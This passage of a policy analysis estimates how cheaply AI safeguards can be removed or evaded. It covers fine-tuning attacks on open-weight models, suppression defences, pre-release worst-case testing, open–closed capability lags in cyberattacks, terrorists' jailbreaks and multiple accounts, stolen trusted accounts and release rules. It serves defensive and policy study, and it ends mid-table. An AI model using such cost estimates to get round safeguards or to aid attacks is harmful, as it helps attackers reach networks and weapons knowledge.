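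An attacker may not need to retrain the model. O'Brien's team found that a model trained on data filtered to exclude a subject could still answer questions about it when given a relevant document. Human experts search and read better than novices, so a model that knows the subject may still be more useful than one that has to look everything up. As far as Casper and colleagues know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

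Filtering seems to work when a developer can remove a whole area of science, but it does little to preserve refusals, because refusing is a habit that doesn't depend on special knowledge. One attempt at filtering for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was ineffective. Cybersecurity is especially difficult to filter because people learn to attack and defend software from much the same material, and removing all of it would make the model a poor programming assistant.

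A related method trains the dangerous knowledge into a small, separate part of the model, which the developer can cut out before publishing the weights. The developer then has two models from one training run and can offer the complete one through trusted access. An attacker with the public version would have to find the data and train the knowledge back in.

### A large gain from a low price

In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi tried to strengthen filtering by making the model worse at the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up a fifth of the training text. Then, every 50 training steps, they added a step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents.

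They measured resistance by fine-tuning each model on medical papers until it predicted medical text as well as a model trained on all the data. The last column below uses the same formula and processor speed as before.

| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Increase | Processor time to undo both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 390,000 | 3 times | 0.7 seconds |
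| 224 million | 120,000 | 470,000 | 4 times | 1.6 seconds |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 1.58 million | 14 times | 12 seconds |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 2.09 million | 20 times | 32 seconds |

The increase is large, and it grew with each step up in model size. A standard unlearning method, applied to the largest model after training, raised the requirement only from 100,000 to 150,000 tokens. Even the strongest defence in the table can be removed with about half a minute of computing, which costs less than four cents.

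Larger models would cost more to attack. The largest model had nine times as many parameters as the smallest and took about 49 times as much processor time. If that pattern held up to 32 billion parameters, undoing the defence would take just under four hours and cost about $15. An extrapolation this long could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. Glarou and Jaggi also used slightly gentler settings on their largest model.

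The measure also makes the attack look more successful than it was. On medical test questions, the suppressed models still did worse than the filtered ones after a much longer attack, which used about eight times as many tokens for the largest model. Learning to predict medical text is evidently easier than regaining all the medical knowledge. This probably helps explain why O'Brien's team, who tested whether their model could answer questions, needed hundreds of millions of tokens, while Glarou and Jaggi needed 100,000.

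Even if developers combined the best results, an attack would still be cheap. If suppression multiplied the $50 cost of undoing O'Brien's filter by 20, the attacker would pay $1,000, or $1 per person if 1,000 people used the result. Raising the cost of the computation from $50 to $1 million would take a 20,000-fold increase. Developers should still use these methods when the side effects are small, because some attackers lack the skill, data or patience for even a cheap training run. But they shouldn't treat a 20-fold increase in resistance as a reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without the defence.

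Developers would benefit from a way to prove that a model resists retraining without having to attack it. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) showed that one natural approach, measuring how much information about the dangerous subject remains in the model, does not provide this proof. A model with no such information left is not necessarily slow to recover it.

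Two models can behave identically but learn at very different speeds. Suppose a model's output depends on one number, *w*, and someone rewrites *w* as 10*u*. The output stays the same, but a small change in *u* has ten times the effect that the same change in *w* had. The training signal for *u* is therefore ten times as strong, so with the same settings, each training step changes *u* by ten times as much as it would have changed *w*. Together, these two factors of ten make the output move 100 times as far per step.

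Rosati and colleagues constructed a case where a model contained no relevant information and still recovered in a single step. Real models may be less fragile, and removing information can still slow an attacker down. But developers can't guarantee a minimum attack cost from the amount of information left at release. They must either make assumptions about how attackers will train the model or measure the cost by experiment.

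Such measurements matter for Moonshot's latest release. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it planned to publish. The launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company must have made the reduction after pretraining.

How long the model stays weak at writing exploits depends on what Moonshot changed. If the company suppressed a skill the model had already learned, a short round of training might bring it back. If the company left out practice at writing exploits, the model has less skill to recover, so an attacker would have to supply the practice. That takes suitable exercises, a way to check the answers and much more computation than removing refusals.

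### Testing the worst case before release

A developer can try to estimate the most an attacker could achieve with its model by attacking the model itself before releasing the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the method malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using reinforcement learning on specially chosen tasks. The model could browse the web during its biology training. For cybersecurity, it practised on capture-the-flag challenges, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems.

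The retrained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" capability level in both fields. It may have added slightly, but not substantially, to what other open models could already do in biology. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, according to its summary of the study, *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*.

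This is a much better test than counting refusals. It measures what the model could do after an attacker removes the safeguards and adds new skills. The evidence from DeepSeek and Kimi supports the assumption that attackers will remove the safeguards. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

Thinking Machines Lab's assessment of Inkling, published in July 2026, included a fine-tuning study to bring out the model's worst-case abilities. The company also ran its own tests for dangerous knowledge and misuse, and gave four outside organisations early access. Among these, FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

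Thinking Machines Lab also considered whether Inkling would make existing dangerous capabilities easier to use. The company noted that a model can do this even if it is less capable than the leading models, because it is easier to customise or because it handles images and sound. A test of maximum ability would miss this effect, because it doesn't measure how soon an ordinary attacker could reach that maximum.

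OpenAI's comparison with o3 guards against the "boiling frog" problem better than a comparison with open models alone, because a fixed capability level doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But its value depends on the company's judgement about where to set it, and both companies were judging their own products.

The result also depends on how hard the testers tried. A developer has skilled staff and plenty of processors, so it may get further at first than most attackers could. But its test ends on the release date, while attackers can keep working with whatever methods and data appear later. If the cost of a given attack halves every year, one that costs $100,000 at release will cost $12,500 three years later.

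Developers could report a model's dangerous abilities at several retraining budgets, with staff time included. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hard cyber tasks before retraining, 35% after testers spend $10,000 on retraining and 36% after they spend $100,000. The score has probably levelled off, at least for that method. If the last figure is 50% instead, the testers haven't found the limit, and the developer should keep testing before it publishes the weights, because it can't take them back.

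## Whether attackers simply move to the weakest model

Attackers who can switch freely between models need only pay the cost of attacking the cheapest one that can do the task. Critics of strict safeguards therefore argue that once one capable model's weights are public, making other models harder to misuse protects nobody. The counterargument is that only the best models can do some tasks, so the cost of an attack for those tasks still depends on the best models' safeguards.

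An attacker who is refused may switch models, give up or keep trying on the same service. Both sides consider only the first response, assuming that attackers compare prices and move at once. Suppose 100 attackers use a hosted model and 60 would succeed, but the provider then blocks them all. Ten give up, ten keep trying (five of them successfully) and 80 switch to another model. If the other model is nearly as good and 55% of those who switch succeed, the block reduces successful attacks only from 60 to 49. If 5% succeed, it reduces them to 9. If 50 people give up instead of ten, leaving 40 to switch, there are 27 successes even at the 55% rate.

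Researchers have measured how good the substitutes are many times. They know far less about how many people switch.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Testers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking a leading open model, finding the first closed model that did as well, and counting the months between the two releases. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used outside data to put the lag at four to eight months. That estimate is now out of date, and the newer ones depend heavily on what the testers measured.

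CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the same model five months behind on short cybersecurity tasks. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind on those tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

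In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated a slightly longer lag for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. The gap in general ability looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, 177 days behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on December 8 that K3.1 Pro matched a closed Anthropic model from June in simulated network attacks.

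| Source | Open model | What the testers compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | A suite of benchmarks | About 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks; network attacks | 4 months; nearly 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | A combined cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 3 months |
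| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Network attacks | About 4½ months |

Part of the variation comes from the date of measurement. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's measure. The lag grew to 93 days because no better open model appeared in the next 29 days.

These figures don't measure how long an attacker has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between releases from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute and from the protection defenders have put in place. An attacker who can jailbreak the hosted model doesn't have to wait, while one who can't pay for five servers may have to wait until someone else posts an altered copy online.

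The danger from open-weight models can also grow while their lag behind closed models stays steady. AISI judged in December that the gap had "broadly held", but closed models had made some of their largest gains in cyber ability in the spring, and open-weight models reached a comparable level in the autumn.

### Tasks that still need the best models

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows that an open model can be a good substitute for one task and useless for another. One of the tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran on it in July used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target, on none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models achieved it on 20 on average.

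The other test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack took 32 steps, which the testers thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the closed models' outer safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not be able to get the same results from those models.

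One success in ten may be enough for a patient attacker. At that rate, 22 runs give a 90% chance of at least one success, whereas a model that succeeds seven times in ten needs two. In the simulation, failed runs used only computing time, because nobody was defending the network and setting off an alert carried no penalty. In a real network, 20 failed runs would give the defenders 20 chances to notice. The one-in-ten rate also comes from only ten runs, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 45%.

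By December, open models could do more. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports AISI's results for three new simulated networks.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company with baseline security, attacker already inside | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Tighter security, attacker starts outside | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
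| Well secured, with no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. An attacker also pays for failed runs, so if those cost the same, the total cost per success was about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second. Both amounts are small compared with what a criminal could demand from a company.

The open model K3.1 Pro failed in all twelve runs on the third network, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 22%, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models succeeded in every run they completed there. K3.1 Pro is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker who wants to enter a well-secured network, and OpenAI's safeguards still matter. Those safeguards do much less to protect a small company with ordinary security, because K3.1 Pro can already attack it and refused none of the tasks.

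Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot had cut hacking data before publishing the model's weights. The cut evidently left K3.1 Pro with enough skill to attack whole networks well, but it may have weakened the model's ability to develop exploits, which AISI didn't test.

Much crime requires less skill than any of these tests. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic attackers rarely do extra work unless forced to, and that they still profit from flaws that are several years old. The objection is probably right about these attackers. Almost any current model can improve a phishing message or copy a website, so stronger defences on the best model won't stop them.

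### The time a lag gives defenders

If open models catch up within months, safeguards on closed models can only delay misuse, though the delay may still be very useful. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls it an adaptation buffer, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* defines as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner considers using that time well more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop capabilities from spreading.

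Defenders' head start over attackers depends on the safeguards of the leading hosted models. If anyone could jailbreak the strongest model for $58 on the day it came out, attackers would have its abilities as soon as defenders did. Hosted safeguards can therefore be useful even if every attacker eventually switches to an open model.

How useful they are depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose defenders halve the number of exposed systems every *h* months, and open models catch up after *L* months. The share of systems still exposed at that point is

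2^(−*L*/*h*).

| Time to halve the exposed systems | Exposed after 3 months | After 5 months | After 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |
| 6 months | 71% | 56% | 40% |
| 24 months | 92% | 87% | 79% |

Software that updates itself belongs near the top of the table, and a hospital with old equipment belongs lower down. When the lag shrinks from eight months to five, fast defenders lose very little, but those who need six months to halve their exposure have 56% of their systems still exposed instead of 40%. Papadatos, a critic of open release, makes a similar point in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*: hospitals can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week.

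Defenders can do more than repair software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the possible measures into avoidance, defence and remedy. A hospital facing ransomware might avoid some attacks by taking old machines off the internet, defend against others by detecting the intruder early, and remedy the damage by restoring its records from backups, which works whichever model the attacker used.

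Publishing a fix can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users had received the update. This worked for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore have to count the time until users install a fix, not just the time until someone writes it.

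Open models have also helped defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI models attacked its systems in July, according to The Next Web. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more. Some weeks after the release of GLM-5.3, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that an open model had reached the level of Claude Mythos and little had changed, so an open Mythos in April would have been more or less fine. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures called "Black October" followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the earlier view but admitted to being nervous about it.

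The premise was a little too strong. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, score GLM-5.3 at 160 on the cyber index that Barry used, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview and 171 for the leading closed models, though some of these scores come from only a few tests. A few quiet weeks are also weak evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a tool and victims need time to discover a break-in. Lambert's better argument is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for instance, works only if the attacker gets people to visit a particular website.

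A delay of five months achieves much less in biology than in software. Installing a software fix closes the flaw for good, whatever model the next attacker has. But knowledge of how to make a dangerous virus remains dangerous, and defences take years, as Amodei warned. The UK AI Security Institute found that people without a scientific background who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology laboratory plan as people who had only the internet. For example, if 10% of the internet group succeeded, about 34% of the other group would.

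That study covered written plans, not laboratory work, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Open models have since overtaken models of that age in general ability. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter than the figures above. Even a lag of eight months would mostly postpone the danger, unless governments used the time to begin work that takes years.

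### Which models attackers have chosen

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that attackers had run using Claude. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) calls it the first large-scale campaign of its kind conducted almost entirely by AI, and *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts the automated share of operations at 80 to 90%. The attackers chose a hosted model, whose provider could watch them, even though they could have downloaded an open model and worked unseen. Open models were then six to ten months behind in cybersecurity. The choice is consistent with the idea that demanding attackers need the best model, but Claude may also just have been more convenient.

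The companies that copied Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts continued after Anthropic closed its service to China. They wanted Claude's own answers, so another model would have been a poor substitute.

Some terrorists have used hosted models too. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* describes a study of the Nigerian group Boko Haram, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich of the University of Cambridge and based on 57 interviews with 27 former members. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that both of the group's factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek for planning, weapons and logistics. When safeguards blocked them, members tried jailbreaks, deceptive requests and multiple accounts. Juelich told AFP that they also had dedicated AI units and organised training, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle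 tweaks*.

The multiple accounts suggest that these users didn't give up easily. Their use of six models could mean that members switched after a refusal, or simply that different people liked different tools. All six are available as ordinary chat services, but DeepSeek and Meta have also published weights, and the names alone don't show whether anyone ran a downloaded copy. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* adds that safety filters didn't reliably prevent misuse. If the hosted services gave the group enough help, it had little reason to look elsewhere, so its choice doesn't show what it would do if every hosted service became hard to misuse.

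Juelich found that the group's use of AI was still conventional, although some former members said it had earlier considered mass-casualty weapons. A group that turned to such weapons would need more help from a model and might choose a different one.

Other extremists are persistent in much the same way as Boko Haram. Researchers who follow their channels told the German broadcaster DW that members share prompts, work together to get the answers they want and split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

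Altered open models would seem to suit terrorists better. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorist use of the internet, tested two such models in 2026, and they complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests. Using them requires no account, and no provider keeps a record. These are reasons terrorists might switch, but they don't show that any have. The organisation has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help. These involved at least 11 different tools, but that count doesn't show why the attackers chose them.

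Public cases don't reliably show how much misuse involves hosted models and how much involves downloaded ones, because providers see misuse of their own services but nobody routinely sees misuse of downloaded copies. Suppose 1,000 people misuse models, 300 through hosted services and 700 with downloaded copies. Providers catch half of the 300, and the police learn about 1% of the 700. The public record then contains 157 cases, and 96% of them involve hosted models, even though 70% of the people used downloaded copies.

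Interviews avoid that bias because former members can describe tools that no provider monitors. But the 27 people Juelich interviewed had all left the same organisation, and they may know little about what its technical units did after they left.

### Following the users whom providers block

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to find out what people do after being blocked. Providers could start with the accounts they ban for serious misuse. They could compare coded versions of payment details and device data to count how many banned users return under another name and how many move to a competitor. They would still not know whether the rest had given up or downloaded a model.

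Cloud companies that host open models could fill part of that gap. When a large provider tightens its filters on a known date, these hosts could check whether similar requests to their own models rise over the following weeks. If 100 requests a day disappear from the provider's service and 80 appear on the hosted models, most users have probably switched. The hosts would need to compare several such dates, because news events and new models also change what people ask for.

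Only investigators can see much of what happens on private machines. Police who seize a suspect's computer could record which models it holds, which services the suspect used and in what order. Interviewers could ask former members what they did after a model refused a request, which would make a study like Juelich's far more informative about whether attackers move to the weakest model. Police records would miss people who are never caught, and interviews would miss members who never leave.

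An experiment could measure how inconvenience affects people's willingness to switch models. Researchers would pay volunteers to get harmless but artificially forbidden information from a model, then block them. They would then offer each volunteer an open model that took five minutes, an hour or a day to set up, with the set-up time assigned at random. With 200 volunteers in each group, they could estimate the percentage who switch, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The results would apply more to casual misusers than to terrorists or spies, because volunteers working for a small payment have a weaker motive.

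The answer will probably differ between kinds of attacker, so researchers should report it separately for each. If blocked fraudsters reappear on an open model within days and do just as well, the objection is correct for fraud. If people seeking help with biological weapons mostly stop asking, and investigators rarely find altered models on the computers they seize, hosted safeguards prevent more harm than a comparison of prices suggests. If spies keep opening new accounts with the strongest provider, they still need something the open models can't do.

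## How release rules can use attacker cost

Developers and governments have to decide on releases before they know what blocked attackers will turn to instead. They can compare an estimate of attack cost with attackers' budgets to get a rough idea of who could misuse the model, but few current rules use such estimates.

### Attacker effort in current rules

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, comes closest to naming an attacker's budget. It considers two kinds of attacker who might want chemical or biological weapons. One is a person or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. The other is a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and help from people with recent doctorates. If a model could replace the rare experts such a team needs, Anthropic recommends that even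 this team be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably.

That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. For its own models, it plans to extend the protections it already uses against less skilled attackers to more kinds of request. The first version of the policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its advice to the industry. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

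Anthropic promises that its existing protections include filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, a standard that could be measured. If that means the system in the 2025 public trial, the standard rests on one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of attempts, and one success is too few to set it precisely. Attackers have also improved since 2025, so a filter as good as the old one may now take less effort to break. Outsiders can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which argues that the protections are good enough, is a redacted version of an internal document.

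The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) accepts three kinds of argument about malicious users: that they won't get dangerous help even with a jailbreak, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. The company chooses a measurement and a threshold for each safeguard, but the framework gives no general numerical threshold. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the standard "super vague" and complained that it didn't make clear how much assurance would be enough. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the company was revising the framework.

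GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. As evidence of better safeguards, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent and equally likely to succeed, an attacker would need eight attempts for at least an even chance against Astra and two against the older model. Real requests vary in their chance of success. Outer filters and bans also add to the attacker's cost, so the true cost may be far higher, but the refusal rate doesn't show by how much.

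Both companies also allow for competitors with weaker safeguards. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protections. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The last condition is weak if protection is measured by attack cost, because a model that costs $60 to break is more protective than a competitor's that costs $58. At Anthropic, a risk report that relies heavily on this kind of comparison needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company.

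The laws mostly build on such company policies. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's RAISE Act also relies on developers' own safety plans. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for both acts and the EU AI Act. These laws can hold a company to its promises, but none sets a minimum cost for an attack.

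The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, addresses attacks more directly. It calls for safeguards that are robust enough against jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks, taking the method of release into account, but doesn't define "robust enough" in dollars or hours. The AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Read strictly, the code would be very hard for a dangerous open-weight model to satisfy, since removing its refusals may cost only a few dollars. Whether such a model complies therefore depends largely on what regulators accept as robust enough.

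In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian act and the European code. Unlike the company's older framework, it uses legal thresholds based on computation. These thresholds are easy to check and help decide which models a law covers. But the computation used to train a model stays the same when someone discovers a cheap way to misuse it.

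The US government's voluntary review of new frontier models exempts American open-weight models, so it leaves out the releases that developers can't reverse.

### Trusted access and stolen accounts

Trusted access relies on the argument that people given wider permissions won't misuse them. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives security experts more capable and more permissive models for defensive work, in graduated tiers. For Astra, OpenAI planned to give the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first, and then to more defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme.

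OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Astra therefore has at least three attack costs, one each for flagged, ordinary and vetted accounts.

Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons. In a non-binding plan from October 2024, which is still on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) described checking whether a partner is trustworthy overall and whether the intended use is beneficial. The plan didn't specify what evidence a partner would need for either.

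An identity check makes it harder for a banned attacker to return, and a check on purpose can turn away someone who gives their real identity but has no good reason to ask about toxins. Neither reliably stops an employee of a legitimate laboratory who decides to misuse its account, though the provider would know whom to report.

An attacker can also steal an account that has already passed the checks. Suppose a stolen trusted account costs $2,000 and the attacker needs 500 answers. If the provider never notices, one account is enough, and $2,000 is far less than the minimum of $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak on the best-defended ordinary APIs. If the provider closes each stolen account after 50 answers, the attacker needs ten accounts and pays $20,000, so breaking the ordinary API might be cheaper.

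Stricter vetting does little to raise an attacker's costs if accounts are easy to steal. Suppose a forged application costs $1,000 to prepare and the provider catches nine out of ten, so each accepted account costs an average of $10,000. If a stolen account sells for $2,000, the attacker will buy one instead. Catching 99 out of 100 forgeries raises the average cost of a forged account to $100,000, but the attacker still pays $2,000. The provider would do better to require a physical security key, or to investigate when a hospital's account is suddenly used to attack web servers.

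The risk of a stolen account also grows with the number of trusted accounts. If each has a 0.1% chance of being stolen in a year, a programme with 10,000 accounts will lose about ten, while one with 500 will probably lose none. A smaller programme is safer but leaves out more defenders. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their systems.

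### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI has proposed a simpler test that every provider of a leading model could take. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which Timm and colleagues published with the leaderboard, no known or easily discovered jailbreak built from a set of common techniques should reliably get a model to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed the test, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

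The standard sets no minimum attack cost. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can meet it with publicly described defences that several of their competitors already use. They add that if a cheap automated search can find a weakness, the developer can find and fix it just as easily. A company that fails the standard will therefore struggle to argue that it is unreasonable. Because the result is a pass or a fail, regulators also don't have to choose between attack cost estimates of $206 and $954, which are for the same model and domain and differ only in method.

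A failure is much more informative than a pass. FAR.AI warns that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure, partly because the test leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, co-written by one of the leaderboard's researchers, mentions a universal jailbreak that made GPT-5.6 Sol help with cyberattacks.

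The 75% bar for a universal jailbreak also excludes weaker jailbreaks that could pass it in combination. One that works on 60% of requests doesn't count, but an attacker with two such jailbreaks would get answers to 84% of requests if their failures were independent. Developers might also train their filters on the published techniques without making their models much safer against others. FAR.AI plans to revise the list, and keeping part of each new version secret until the test would reduce that second problem.

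A government could adopt the standard as a minimum for hosted models. But passing it wouldn't show that a particularly dangerous model was safe enough, because that depends on how many attackers would still succeed and how much harm they could do.

### From testers' hours to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for a hypothetical AI assistant accessed through an API. Its method uses the time testers need to get past the safeguards to estimate the extra harm the assistant would cause each year.

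Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Testers try to get answers, and the developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. For each tester, the developer then plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent on evasion, which gives an attack cost curve.

Banning the testers would keep interrupting their search, so the developer instead tells them when it would have banned them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and that time determines the penalty. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that testers can't use, presumably including buying stolen accounts.

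The next step brings in the attackers' patience. Let *a* be the expected number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one and *p*(*t*) the chance of success after *t* days of work. The expected yearly damage is

*a* × *D* × (the average of *p*(*t*) over the times people are willing to spend).

In this calculation, safeguards add time to an attack. An attacker who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r*/*Q* days for *r* requests. If evading the safeguards takes another *E*(*r*) days, the same requests take *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days. After *r* requests, the attacker has the same chance of success as without safeguards, but some attackers will have given up by then.

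Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack that takes 200 requests, at ten a day. Only those who finish can succeed, and each of them has a 10% chance. Evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, or 100 days in total. Without an AI assistant, the same work would take 150 days.

| Situation | Days of work | People who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 1 | 0.1 |
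| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 30 | 3 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 120 | 2 | 0.2 |

The unprotected assistant adds 2.9 successful attacks a year, and the protected one adds 0.1. If evasion took more than 130 days, the assistant would no longer save an attacker any time. (In the paper's printed formula for the situation with no assistant, the success curve is the one for the unprotected model. That must be a slip, because the definitions just above it provide a separate curve.)

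Clymer and colleagues also want the developer to keep testing after release and correct any dangerous deployment within a month. They simulated what would happen if someone suddenly found a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the acceptable level, because attackers still needed time to do the work. A correction within a month would then be fast enough. They chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, though, and left open what to do about harms that need only a few requests or a few days. The method therefore suits a long biological project better than a cyberattack that a model can finish overnight.

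Clymer and colleagues consider only beginners with less than $30,000, which excludes well-funded groups. They also fix the number of attempts, so their model leaves out people who try only because the assistant has made the attack easier. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more useful than having no model. Its main use is to show which inputs could change the decision.

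### A thousand invented attackers

A simpler calculation uses money instead of time. It assumes 1,000 attackers, of whom 900 have $100 each, 90 have $5,000 each and 10 have $250,000 each. Anyone who can afford a universal jailbreak buys one. The prices for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are FAR.AI's averages. For the two stronger models, the calculation uses FAR.AI's lower bound as the price.

All 1,000 attackers can pay $58, but only 100 can pay $278 and only 10 can pay $14,200. With open weights, all 1,000 can use the model once one of them has paid to remove its safeguards and shared the result. They still need somewhere to run it. Running a model with a trillion parameters costs $64 an hour by the earlier estimate, so $100 pays for about an hour and a half, though users can share a server.

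The calculation assumes that the prices are right, that attackers will spend all their money and that nobody shares a jailbreak. It also assumes that attackers can't pool their money or switch to a cheaper model, that the provider doesn't ban anyone and that the model is equally useful to every attacker. The table shows the effect of changing some of these assumptions one at a time.

| Assumption | Attackers at $58 | Attackers at $278 | Attackers at $14,200 |
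|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| True prices are twice as high | 100 | 100 | 10 |
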